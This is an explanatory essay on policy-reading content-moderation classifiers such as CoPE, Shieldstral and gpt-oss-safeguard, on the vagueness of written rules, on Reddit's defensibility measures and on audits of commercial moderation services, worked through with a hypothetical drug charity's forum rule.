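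A post that offers home-grown cannabis for sale violates a policy that forbids all drug sales, so its correct label is 1. Under a policy that exempts cannabis, the correct label for the same post is 0. A model that ignores the policy must give the same answer both times and get one wrong, so training rewards the model for using the policy text to get both right.

The CoPE team applied this idea to seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and incivility. For each subject they wrote a "seed" policy of moderate strictness, with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They then wrote four more versions, from very permissive to very strict, by moving items between the two lists, and worded each one differently. For some subjects, they also made three to five finer variants of each of the five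 versions. One might drop a single protected group from a hate-speech policy and change nothing else. For those subjects, one seed gives roughly 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same posts.

The large changes to the policy teach the model that very different documents can govern the same subject. The small changes matter more for letting a deployer adjust the policy by editing a sentence, because in those cases deleting a few words is enough to change whether a post is a violation.

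CoPE is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. It outputs a single token, 0 or 1, in less than 200 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The method requires training policies clear enough for independent readers to reach nearly identical labels. The team revised the policies until reworded versions produced the same results, and left out any rule that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. A lot of ordinary moderation needs such rules, for example bans on health misinformation or on questions asked in bad faith.

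Chakrabarti and colleagues expect that a model trained on the extremes can follow any policy between them. That seems plausible for policies that differ in strictness, but it is less clear for a policy that is unusual in some other way, such as one that groups two kinds of content that the training policies always kept separate.

### Scoring the answer to a question

Shieldstral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, reduces the policy to a yes-or-no question. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen its training data and to moderate the inputs and outputs of its assistant, Vibe. Even a single company can need different rules for such different jobs.

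The 3-billion-parameter model takes three input fields. The "instruct" field describes the setting and how strict to be, the "query" field holds the question, and the "document" field holds the text or image to judge. The charity might put "Does this message offer to sell drugs?" in the query field and "Fresh batch in, ten each" in the document field.

The model then computes how strongly it favours "yes" and "no" as the next word. These two numbers, z_yes and z_no, can take any value, so a formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

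s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It is 0.5 if they are equal, about 0.88 if z_yes is larger by 2, and about 0.12 if z_yes is smaller by 2. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation, but a deployer can change that threshold. The deployer doesn't have to wait for the model to generate reasoning, and the model runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

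Most of the training material consists of 45.2 million text samples based on public datasets, which often follow incompatible policies, as the scores on Aegis and ToxicChat showed. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) gave each dataset its own instructions, worded as strict, moderate or lenient to match how its annotators had worked, rather than forcing all the datasets into one taxonomy. The model can then learn to associate the disagreements between datasets with the wording of the instructions. But the team also removed samples whose labels another language model disputed, which gets rid of plain mistakes but probably also some honest labels that reflected an unusual policy.

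The rest of the method relies on contrastive pairs, in which the same text appears with two questions that have different answers. One training text urges somebody to wait until people are asleep and then set the place on fire. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A model that has only learned to detect nastiness answers "yes" to both and gets one wrong. To get enough close cases, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless sentences so that they violated one category but not its neighbour, which produced about 4.4 million samples.

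This resembles CoPE's training, but CoPE's policies place the boundary of hate speech in different places, while Shieldstral's questions are mostly about which of two harms a text contains. Shieldstral's short question may be enough to enforce the charity's ban on selling, but CoPE's training looks closer to the task of enforcing two pages of exceptions.

### What the makers' own tests can show

To test CoPE, its makers held back some posts and some policy variants from training, then gave the model pairs drawn from these. They gave the same policies to GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI. They also ran two classifiers that they counted as fixed-taxonomy models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on subjects that fell within those models' categories. (ShieldGemma does accept a written policy, so the label is debatable.) These are the F1 scores that Chakrabarti and colleagues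 report, out of 100:

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own set | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Sexual content, own set | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm, own set | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Incivility, own set | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Harassment, own set | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE beats Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on a hate-speech dataset that CoPE's makers built, but by only one point on Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset that other researchers made. Two explanations fit these results, and both may be partly true. The first is that the makers' dataset may favour their own model. The second is that Ethos applies one conventional definition of hate speech throughout, so a fixed classifier with a conventional built-in policy should do well on it. Reading a policy should give an advantage only where policies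 vary, and of these two datasets, only the makers' includes varying policies.

Llama Guard's result on sexual content supports the second. Every post it flagged was a violation under the test policies, but it caught only 43% of the violations. One would expect this from a competent classifier whose policy is narrower than the test policies. A deployer with one of the broader policies would still have violations go unflagged.

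All the models did poorly on harassment. GPT-4o caught only 17% of violations, with no false alarms, even though it was given the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the subject is inherently hard or their data was inconsistent. They don't report separate results for drug sales, the subject that would interest the charity most.

A test like this can show that the training worked as intended and that the model changes its verdict on a post when the policy changes, even for policy variants it wasn't trained on. Researchers have little alternative to building such a test, because most public datasets come without the guidelines their annotators followed, which leaves no policy to give the model. But the same people wrote the training and test policies, from the same seeds, in the same format and after the same clean-up, and they tested only in American English. The results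 therefore don't show how the model would handle a policy that the charity's volunteer coordinator wrote in an afternoon.

Mistral went further to separate its test from its training. Calvi and colleagues wrote 52 new narrow categories for the test, wrote 90 fixed questions by hand for these categories and the broader groups that contain them, and used different language models to generate the texts. For the question "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?", one text describes an attack and the text paired with it describes a kidnapping. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3 and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1, so at least one other company's model can beat Mistral's on this test.

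The 91.3, however, should be judged against a baseline well above zero. On a validation set that Mistral made by the same recipe, a version of the model without any safety training never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so "yes" was the correct answer in about 62% of cases. A program that always said "yes" would therefore get an F1 of about 77. Shieldstral scored 61 on this set after training on public data alone, 84 with the generated contrastive texts, and 89 after the team blended several versions of the model. So its ability to tell neighbouring categories apart came largely from synthetic pairs that look much like the ones in the test.

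Both texts in a test pair are also harmful in some way, so the test is good for checking whether the model's answer depends on the question but poor for measuring over-flagging. The charity would want to know how the model treats a harmless reply about fentanyl, and the test includes no such replies.

OpenAI set a harsher standard for gpt-oss-safeguard. It supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every one of them right. The larger version managed this for 46.3% of inputs and the smaller for 43.6%, while the general-purpose models they came from managed about 32%. Those figures sound worse than they are. If there were five policies and the model judged each correctly 85% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 44% of the time. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.)

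On public test sets, a model that reads the deployer's policy has no clear advantage over a fixed classifier. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.9 on ToxicChat, using policies that OpenAI chose for the purpose. These scores are roughly level with Qwen3Guard's loose mode and well ahead of its strict mode, so the fixed classifier does as well only if one of its two settings happens to match the test set's policy. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for the more complex risks. A deployer with a stable policy and a large budget may be better off training its own classifier.

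### Decision models

Speed was the best practical argument for fixed classifiers, and it weakened considerably in the autumn of 2026. In September the company TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a language model that returns numbers instead of text. As Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, a user supplies some text and a set of questions, and Jev returns numbers such as the probability of a "yes" or of each option in a list. It handles the questions in parallel, so many take about as long as one. TypeSafe's founder claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev is two orders of magnitude faster than existing language models on such tasks. People now call models of this kind decision models. Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models on one's own computer, measured an average of 91 milliseconds per decision for one of them playing Pac-Man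 on a laptop.

Two decision models for content moderation followed in October. Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, which takes a deployer's policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories. Ponak and colleagues say it is fast enough for live chat. Zentropi released a new member of the CoPE family, which it describes in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026).

A language model processes its whole prompt in one pass, then needs another pass for every token it writes. A decision model saves computation by taking its answers from the first pass and stopping there. The original CoPE and Shieldstral were already close to this, since they produce a single token, but they answer one question per call, so a deployer with twelve rules has to make twelve calls for every message.

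Zentropi reports that when all twelve rules are in one prompt, the model's answer on one rule can influence its answers on the others. If a post clearly breaks the rule on threats, for instance, the model may become more likely to label it harassment as well. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, but still suggests rechecking low-confidence decisions one rule at a time before taking a sensitive action.

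Zentropi's software also processes the policy once and reuses the result, since the policy is the same for every message. This saves computation because a serious policy can run to several pages, while the message may be one line.

Prices have fallen far enough that even the charity could check every message. Suppose its policy takes 1,500 tokens and an average message takes 100, so checking 100,000 messages a day uses 160 million tokens. In November, Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) listed CoPE-B-S1 at one cent per million tokens after a free allowance, or $1.60 a day. The general-purpose GPT-5.4, at $2.50 per million, would cost $400 a day. Llama Guard 4 is on the same list at 18 cents per million, so the fixed-taxonomy model is no longer the cheaper option.

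That list also includes each model's score for "steerability", Zentropi's measure of how well a model follows the policy it receives. CoPE-B-S1 gets 0.766, just behind GPT-5.4 at 0.777 and well up from its predecessor's 0.634. Llama Guard 4 gets 0.045, which is unsurprising because Meta trained it on one policy. Claude Opus 4.6, an expensive general-purpose model from Anthropic, gets only 0.516. Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells the model, so the ranking deserves the same caution as the CoPE team's earlier tests. Still, the low score for Opus suggests that a powerful model won't automatically apply a deployer's definition of harm over the one it learned in training.

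A fast model that accepts a policy as input may still use little of it. *PolicyLM-1B*, the hosting company Baseten's page for an earlier, smaller Musubi model, recommends one or two short rules per category, with the decisive clause first, because the policy and the message share a window of 2,048 tokens. It also warns against relying on edits to a single clause, because the model decides mostly from the message's content and doesn't read each clause closely. If the charity added a sentence that let friends share a purchase at cost, the model might still flag their messages. The larger October version may do better, and the charity could check by scoring the same messages before and after the edit.

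## The case for keeping human judgment because written rules are vague

Even a model that reads every clause of a policy closely has to interpret what the words cover. Suppose volunteers on a charity's forum have long enforced the rule "no promotion of drugs". They easily decide to remove a dealer's notice and leave up advice on safer drug use. They might argue over a post that reads "Took two on Saturday, best night of my life", and they will remember what they decided when a similar post appears. People who want to keep human moderators in charge argue that a written policy captures only part of what the volunteers know, and that a model has to fill in the rest from somewhere else.

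### Standards, rules and unclear cases

The problem is much older than classifiers. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic can't settle these cases, because it can be applied only after somebody has decided what counts as a vehicle. Whoever decides has to consider what the rule is for and take responsibility for the result.

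An advertisement is a clear case of "promotion". The happy story about Saturday night is a borderline case, and so is a leaflet on safer injecting, which gives instructions without encouraging anyone to inject.

More exact wording can reduce the number of borderline cases, but it also makes a policy less flexible. Lawyers distinguish standards, such as "don't drive too fast", from rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. Police officers can adapt a standard to fog or an empty road, but two officers may apply it differently, and a prejudiced one can abuse it. A speed limit is easy to enforce and leaves officers little discretion, but it penalises a careful driver doing 70 on a clear night and permits 65 in fog.

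The large platforms began with something close to standards. In 2006 the ten people who reviewed YouTube's videos had a single page of bullet points. Facebook's guidance was still about a page long in 2009, and its moderators had earlier been told largely to take down whatever made them feel bad. Dave Willner, who later co-created CoPE, then wrote most of Facebook's first full rulebook, about 15,000 words long. He reasoned that forty college students told to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist, so he replaced value judgments with things a moderator could observe. In his example, you can tell people to delete photos with orange hats in them, but not photos with ugly clothes.

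Facebook's test for credible threats took the same approach. Moderators looked for a time, a place, a method and a target, and removed any post that specified three of the four. Bullying was harder, because it depends on a history between two people that a moderator can't see. Facebook settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who helped develop the rules, was sure people exploited this one.

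Facebook and YouTube switched to exact rules as the volume of posts grew, their users spread across the world and they outsourced moderation. Those reasons imply that exact rules keep a large, scattered workforce consistent, but not that they are better at picking out the content people object to. A handful of volunteers who know each other can stay consistent by talking, so the charity has less to gain from an orange-hat rule than Facebook had from its rules.

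Vague wording can also be a deliberate choice. Writing on behalf of Reddit, where they both work, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that a rule stated as a principle lets moderators deal with new situations without a rewrite, while an overly specific rule can create loopholes. A dealer who learns that the charity bans drug "sales" can offer his pills free and welcome donations. The rule "No promotion of drugs" would still cover his offer, as long as a sensible person applied it.

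### What a model does with a vague rule

A volunteer can ask another volunteer about an unclear case, but a classifier normally returns a verdict on its own. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a policy prohibiting "offensive content about protected groups". A model can apply this policy using broad cultural associations with offensiveness, and nothing in the text would correct it when those associations differ from the deployer's.

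Hart described a similar failing in judges. A "formalist" judge, faced with a case in the penumbra of a word, may give the word its most obvious ordinary meaning and not see, or pretend not to see, that he had a choice. A model that applied "promotion of drugs" in this way might well flag safer-use advice, since the advice treats drug-taking as normal.

A rule's vagueness is also easier to overlook when a model applies the rule. If forty moderators read a rule in different ways, their manager will hear about it. A single model may look consistent across every message, but that consistency comes from defaults it learned in training. The charity could therefore write its own policy and still have the mismatch that a policy-reading classifier was supposed to fix.

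Even that consistency depends on details of wording and formatting that don't change the policy's substance. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Spotify with 2,115 descriptions that users had typed to create playlists and human moderators had labelled. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, to sort the descriptions into categories such as hate, self-harm or "not violating", and gave it the same policy in several styles. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. It was about 79% accurate with both a concise version and one with altered punctuation, but the two produced different verdicts on some of the same descriptions, which a comparison of average accuracy would miss.

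The team also added facts and examples to the policy in stages, and average accuracy rose, though not evenly across categories. Extra words therefore improved accuracy when they added information but reduced it when they only restated the policy. The team tested only one small, older model, so current models may be less sensitive to punctuation. A deployer can easily check this by classifying the same messages under two layouts of its policy.

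If the volunteers wrongly remove a post, somebody can usually explain why. Palla and colleagues point out that when the policy is in a prompt, the fault may lie in the wording, in the model's interpretation of it, or in an interaction between the two, and that the policy writer, the prompt engineer and the model's provider may all have contributed. They suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of each change to the text and the reason for it. The charity could keep one in a shared document. It would show which edit came just before a change in the verdicts, though not how the model interprets a sentence.

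They worry more that policy teams will write whatever rules the models handle well, choosing sharp yes-or-no rules even where those serve the purpose badly. They compare this with the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which made local stations' output more uniform. The comparison is only a warning, since they measured no such drift in moderation policies. Facebook's orange hats also suggest that scale was pushing platforms toward such rules well before language models could read a policy.

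### What volunteers would lose

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, regard moderation as a way for a community to govern itself, and applying the rules as only one part of it. Moderators also discuss edge cases, members appeal, and the rules change as the community's norms do. The same word can mean different things in two communities, or in one community a year later, but a language model's judgments are based on how people used language in the past.

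Volunteers learn what their community needs partly by dealing with its posts. Neumann and colleagues expect that if a model takes over this work, volunteers will lose expertise, which would weaken the feedback that keeps the rules up to date. Moderators might reword the rules to prevent the model from misreading them, so that what the software can process would come to shape the community's guidelines. They might also keep the actual prompt secret so that people can't use it to evade the filter, and the rules members read would then differ from the ones the model applies.

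The paper also casts doubt on whether a prompt can bind a model at all. Developers rank instructions in a hierarchy, sometimes called a prompt stack. Instructions from the company that built the model come first, followed by those from the business using it, then those from the end user. A moderation policy is one layer in this stack and may conflict with the layers above it. This matters most when a deployer uses a general-purpose model through another company's service. A charity that ran a downloaded policy-reading classifier would write the system message itself, but it would still depend on what the model had learned in training.

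Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't be held accountable and people must be able to contest the outcome. They present no new data. Someone could study whether volunteers lose their feel for a community when a model handles the routine posts, and the answer probably depends on how many posts the volunteers still read. The paper's description of deliberation also fits a forum or a subreddit (one of Reddit's communities) much better than it fits an outsourced review centre.

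The charity can't have people review every message. At ten seconds each, 100,000 messages a day would take about 278 hours to read, or 35 people working eight-hour shifts. It would be more practical to let a model decide the clear cases and send the unclear ones to people, but the charity would then need a way to tell which cases, or which rules, are unclear.

### Measuring ambiguity on Reddit

O'Herlihy and Català tried to measure this using more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model to remove or approve Reddit posts. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether someone could derive each decision from Reddit's rules, the community's own rules and the community's precedents, without adding any premise of their own. They had the second model set out its reasoning and cite a rule before it gave a grade, hoping this would tie the grade to the text.

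There were three grades. A decision is robustly defensible if an explicit rule clearly authorises it, plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it, and indefensible if no rule authorises it or the reasoning relies on ideas that aren't in the rules. The auditor also answered yes or no to an "inverse check", which in effect asks whether the rules could support the opposite decision. Two measures follow from this:

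Defensibility Index = (robustly defensible + plausibly defensible decisions) ÷ all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions where the inverse check is "yes" ÷ all decisions

On a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, the model's F1 against the human moderators' decisions was 45.7%. Its Defensibility Index was 92.3%, and the Ambiguity Index was 18.3%. When the model approved posts that moderators had removed, the auditor found the approval defensible in 79.8% of cases. A test that rewards agreement with past human decisions penalises a model for decisions that the written rules allow, a problem O'Herlihy and Català call the "Agreement Trap".

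The 46.6-point gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index exaggerates the effect. The index counts posts that both the model and the moderators approved, which F1 ignores, and approvals are easy to defend because the post only has to break no rule. A second sample, weighted toward contested cases, allows a fairer comparison. The model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of its 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. The Defensibility Index for that sample was 87.3%, which is 21 points higher than the agreement rate. The paper's 33-point gap for the same sample comes from using F1 instead.

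The Defensibility Index can also reward vagueness. "Remove anything unsuitable" would make almost any removal plausibly defensible, and plausibly defensible decisions count in full.

A defender of human moderators could interpret the 79.8% quite differently from how the study presents it. A moderator who removes a post that the written rules permit may be prejudiced or having a bad day, but may also know something about the community that nobody has written down. The study lists such "implicit norm enforcement" as one source of disagreement, but it reports no separate count of it and doesn't test whether the moderators' decisions suited their communities better. If they often did, a model with excellent defensibility could still be a poor replacement for the volunteers.

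The results also depend on whether the auditor can be trusted. In at least one analysis, the same Gemini model both made the decisions and audited them. An auditor biased toward the model's decisions would surely have produced a high Defensibility Index, which is what O'Herlihy and Català found, although they argue that it would have produced a low one. Their survey, in which 121 people rated 30 of the cases for defensibility, is a better safeguard. The rank correlation with the auditor was 0.66, which is encouraging but rests on few cases. When they repeated the audit 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, with almost no randomness in the model's settings, the auditor judged 44 of the cases indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs. Reddit would like to automate more of its moderation safely, so outsiders need to check a measure that makes its model look twice as good as the usual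 measure does.

The paper's best evidence comes from one community, r/AskReddit, whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. They publish the rules in three versions: bare titles, a sidebar with short descriptions, and a wiki with exceptions and worked examples. The auditor judged the same 37,286 decisions under each version.

| Version of the rules | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
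|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and examples | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Ambiguity fell by 10.8 points in total, 9.4 of them after the first step, which added short descriptions to the rules. For removals alone, ambiguity fell from 32.0% to 10.2%, entirely at that step. The posts, the decisions and the auditor stayed the same, so the wording of the rules is the only plausible cause. Most of the objections above don't apply to this comparison, because any bias in the auditor would have been present under all three versions.

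The Ambiguity Index is flawed because it can count a wrong decision as ambiguous even when the rule is clear. In reruns of the random sample, the inverse check came out "yes" for nearly nine in ten indefensible decisions, as one would expect if the opposite decision were right. Such cases made up about 7 of the 22 points of measured ambiguity in one rerun. On r/AskReddit, however, the number of indefensible decisions fell by only 240, or 0.6% of the total, so they can explain very little of the drop.

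O'Herlihy and Català propose using the two measures to divide the work between the model and people. The model would act alone in communities where the Defensibility Index is at least 90% and the Ambiguity Index is at most 15%, and people would handle everything else. In past data, 78.6% of decisions came from communities that met both thresholds, and 2.72% of those decisions were indefensible, compared with 5.66% overall. Reddit used none of these decisions in live enforcement, so we don't know how members or moderators would react. Supporters of human judgment would still get much of what they want, because people would keep making the decisions where the rules are vague. Moderators who want less routine work would also have a reason to write clearer rules.

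### Finding the vague words in a policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues needed unusually clear policies to train CoPE, so they developed a method for writing them called binocular labeling. A model labels the same posts under two wordings of one policy, and the method draws its information from the differences between the two sets of labels.

1. A person drafts the policy.
2. A language model (the team used Claude 3 Opus) rewrites it with as many different words as possible and the same meaning, format and length. A person tidies up the result.
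3. An automated moderation tool labels a set of posts under the rewritten version, then labels the same posts again under the original. The team used SafetyKit, a tool powered by GPT-4 that accepts written policies.
4. People set aside every post that got the same label twice and read only the mismatches. For each of these they keep the label that is more faithful to the original policy.
5. They revise the original to remove whatever caused the mismatches, with help from the tool's explanations of its labels.
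6. They repeat the process with a new rewrite until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

F1 here measures agreement between the two versions, with one version's labels treated as the truth. Suppose the charity tries this on 1,000 old messages. Its draft forbids "sales" of drugs, and the rewrite forbids "supplying" them. Both versions flag the same 60 messages, the draft alone flags 10 and the rewrite alone flags 30. F1 is 2 × 60 ÷ (2 × 60 + 10 + 30), or 75%, and the volunteers have 40 messages to read instead of 1,000. Many of the 30 turn out to be gifts, shared purchases and offers that welcome donations. The charity had never decided whether those count as sales, so it decides, rewrites the rule and tries again. Now both versions flag the same 85 messages and disagree on 11 others, for an F1 of 94%.

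This is a good answer to the claim that vagueness can't be measured. Human judgment is still needed, as Hart said, because someone has to decide whether a gift is a sale. But the volunteers make that decision once, while drafting, with the difficult messages in front of them.

The method can miss errors in the posts it sets aside because their labels match. If the tool treats safer-use advice as promoting drugs, it may flag the advice under both wordings. The labels then match, F1 goes up and nobody reads the message. High agreement shows that the verdicts survive a paraphrase, but not that they are the verdicts the charity wants. Chakrabarti and colleagues at one point describe their 0.9 threshold as agreement among human readers, but the procedure compares the labels one automated tool gives under two texts. A deployer should therefore also read a random sample of the matches, along with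 some messages it particularly wants to allow.

### Rewriting "no promotion of drugs"

In the four-part format of CoPE's training policies, the charity's house rule might become:

- Definition: promotion means offering, seeking or arranging a supply of drugs, with or without payment, or urging someone to take them.
- Flag: offers of drugs; requests for drugs; directions to a seller; messages that encourage others to start using drugs or to take more.
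- Do not flag: advice on taking drugs more safely; people's accounts of their own use, including happy ones; questions about prices that contain no offer or request; warnings about dangerous batches.
- Borderline: flag an invitation to split an order at cost, since nobody can check the price. Flag a warning that says where the drugs are on sale, but not one that only describes them.

The next table compares this policy with a literal reading of the old rule. The labels come from reading the two texts, and a real model might differ from either.

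| Message | "No promotion of drugs", read literally | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Fresh batch in, ten each, message me" | Flag | Flag |
| "Test for fentanyl first, start with a small amount" | Unclear | Allow |
| "Took two on Saturday, best night of my life" | Flag | Allow |
| "Can anyone get me some tonight?" | Allow | Flag |
| "What's a fair price for these?" | Allow | Allow |
| "Three of us are splitting an order at cost, want in?" | Unclear | Flag |
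| "Blue pills from the van by the station are far too strong, careful" | Allow | Flag |

The request for drugs changes from "allow" to "flag". It was first labelled "allow" because someone who asks for drugs isn't promoting them in the ordinary sense, but the volunteers would always have removed the post because they knew what the rule was for. The happy story changes from "flag" to "allow", and this required the charity to take a position that some of its volunteers may dislike.

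The studies suggest how to write such a text. The r/AskReddit results imply that a short description under each heading provides most of the benefit, so a small charity needn't start with Facebook's 15,000 words. Spotify's test favours bullet points and sections, and Willner's orange hats example shows the value of describing what a reader can see in the message itself. Rules that depend on intent or truth are the hardest to convert, and the charity can't always leave them out as CoPE's makers did. "At cost" is a claim about truth, and the charity could make its rule workable only by forbidding an arrangement between friends that its staff may not mind.

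A precise rule can also fail when every word in it is clear. Schauer (2008) recounts an example that the legal scholar Lon Fuller used against Hart, whose rule bans vehicles from a park. A group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep it out. The charity might face a similar case if a mother writes, "My son got this on Friday: 'Fresh batch in, ten each.' He died that night. Please be careful." Her post contains an offer of drugs at a price. A capable model might recognise that she is quoting the dealer, and the charity could add an exception for quotations, but a dealer could then exploit it by putting his own offer in quotation marks.

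The warning about the blue pills shows another drawback. The classifier flags it under the written policy because it tells readers where to buy them, and a deployer that blocked flagged posts automatically would suppress a message that might save a life. Allowing the post unchanged would advertise the van. A volunteer is not limited to the classifier's two labels and can delete the location, post the rest of the warning at the top of the forum, and write to the author to explain why.

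## What audits show about built-in policies

A deployer's need for its own policy or moderators depends partly on how badly a ready-made policy would serve it. Outsiders can measure this by running a classifier on texts that others have already labelled and counting the disagreements. But test sets, including Aegis and ToxicChat, have their own policies, so a high error rate can mean that the classifier is poor or just that its policy differs from the test set's.

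### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined whether commercial services share the faults that earlier researchers had found, mostly in research models. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that features of African-American English correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than features of white speakers' English did. In 2021, researchers used HateCheck, a suite of small tests for specific skills, to test research models and Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective had fewer faults than the research models but still struggled with negation, reclaimed slurs, and counter-speech that quotes or mentions hate to condemn it.

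The new audit covered Perspective and four other services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hartmann and colleagues worked only from inputs and outputs because they had no access to the models' weights or training data. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries using texts from four public datasets. Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mostly open hate. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation. One ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a race or using a slur.

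In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
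| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The services went wrong in both directions. All five flagged at least four in ten of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and most of them missed half or more of the hate in ToxiGen. (OpenAI's 33% there doesn't fit its reported accuracy of 70%. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that accuracy implies about 54%.)

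Some of this comes from thresholds, which a deployer can often change. Hartmann and colleagues also report how often a service scores a hateful text higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on any threshold and would be 50% for random guessing. Perspective reached 83% on ToxiGen, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate. Google reached 52% on HateXplain, so no threshold would have helped.

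Jigsaw reports 97 to 99% on this measure for Perspective. The audit found 97% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw also published, but 70 to 83% on the other three datasets, which use different definitions of hate.

Results also varied by the group a text was about. Across services, the same measure on ToxiGen ranged from 71 to 90% for texts about women and from 49 to 86% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people. But on HateXplain, most services did at least as well on texts about LGBTQIA+ people as on texts about women, perhaps because open abuse is easier to recognise. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jews, although half of the 400 were harmless.

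That last figure may reflect the topic of the texts rather than abuse. Google's service scores texts for topics such as "religion & belief" and "politics" as well as for abuse, and the audit lists these topics among its categories for Google. The audit then used the highest score among the categories it considered relevant. If those included the topics, a high score may mean only that the service correctly labelled a text as being about religion.

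### Changing one word

A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Hartmann and colleagues took a sentence such as "Being Christian is fun", replaced "Christian" with "Muslim", and compared the scores. The average toxicity score across the services rose from 0.36 to 0.42. They tested 34 pairs of words this way, in about 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,000 pairs based on real posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every sample and at every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. Words for Latin American people mostly lowered it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

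No plausible policy forbids "Being Muslim is fun" but allows "Being Christian is fun", so a difference in their scores is an error whatever the deployer wants. The error may not change the verdict, though, because both scores can fall on the same side of the threshold.

To find which words caused the mistakes, the team masked words in the misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. The names of groups often made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" made hateful ones less likely to be flagged. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. The table gives the range across the five services for the main kinds of false alarm. Its last column sorts the findings in a way the audit didn't.

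| Kind of text | Share of false alarms | Error or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 6–27% | Error under any plausible policy |
| Description of hateful views or events without endorsement | 9–35% | Usually an error, though a children's site might forbid it |
| Slur used without hate | 5–23% | Policy: some deployers ban the word itself |
| Counter-speech | 6–9% | Error, unless the policy bans quoting hate |
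| Reclaimed slur | 0–10% | Depends on who is speaking |
| Abuse of someone outside the protected groups | 2–9% | Policy: many deployers ban insults of any kind |
| Hateful after all | 2–13% | The service was right, in the readers' view |

These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how often the services flag counter-speech. That would take a count of all the counter-speech in the data, including what the services let through.

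The text of a post may not be enough to show whether a slur is reclaimed or abusive. Moderators of a lesbian forum know who their members are, but a classifier that receives a single post can't distinguish a member from an intruder. A better model wouldn't fix this unless the deployer also gave it information about the speaker and the forum.

Implicit hate made up 19 to 28% of the misses. Most deployers would probably consider those errors, but a deployer that bans only slurs and threats would not. It is sometimes impossible to tell whether the provider would, because the documentation for the audited Amazon and Microsoft services didn't explain how they defined hate speech.

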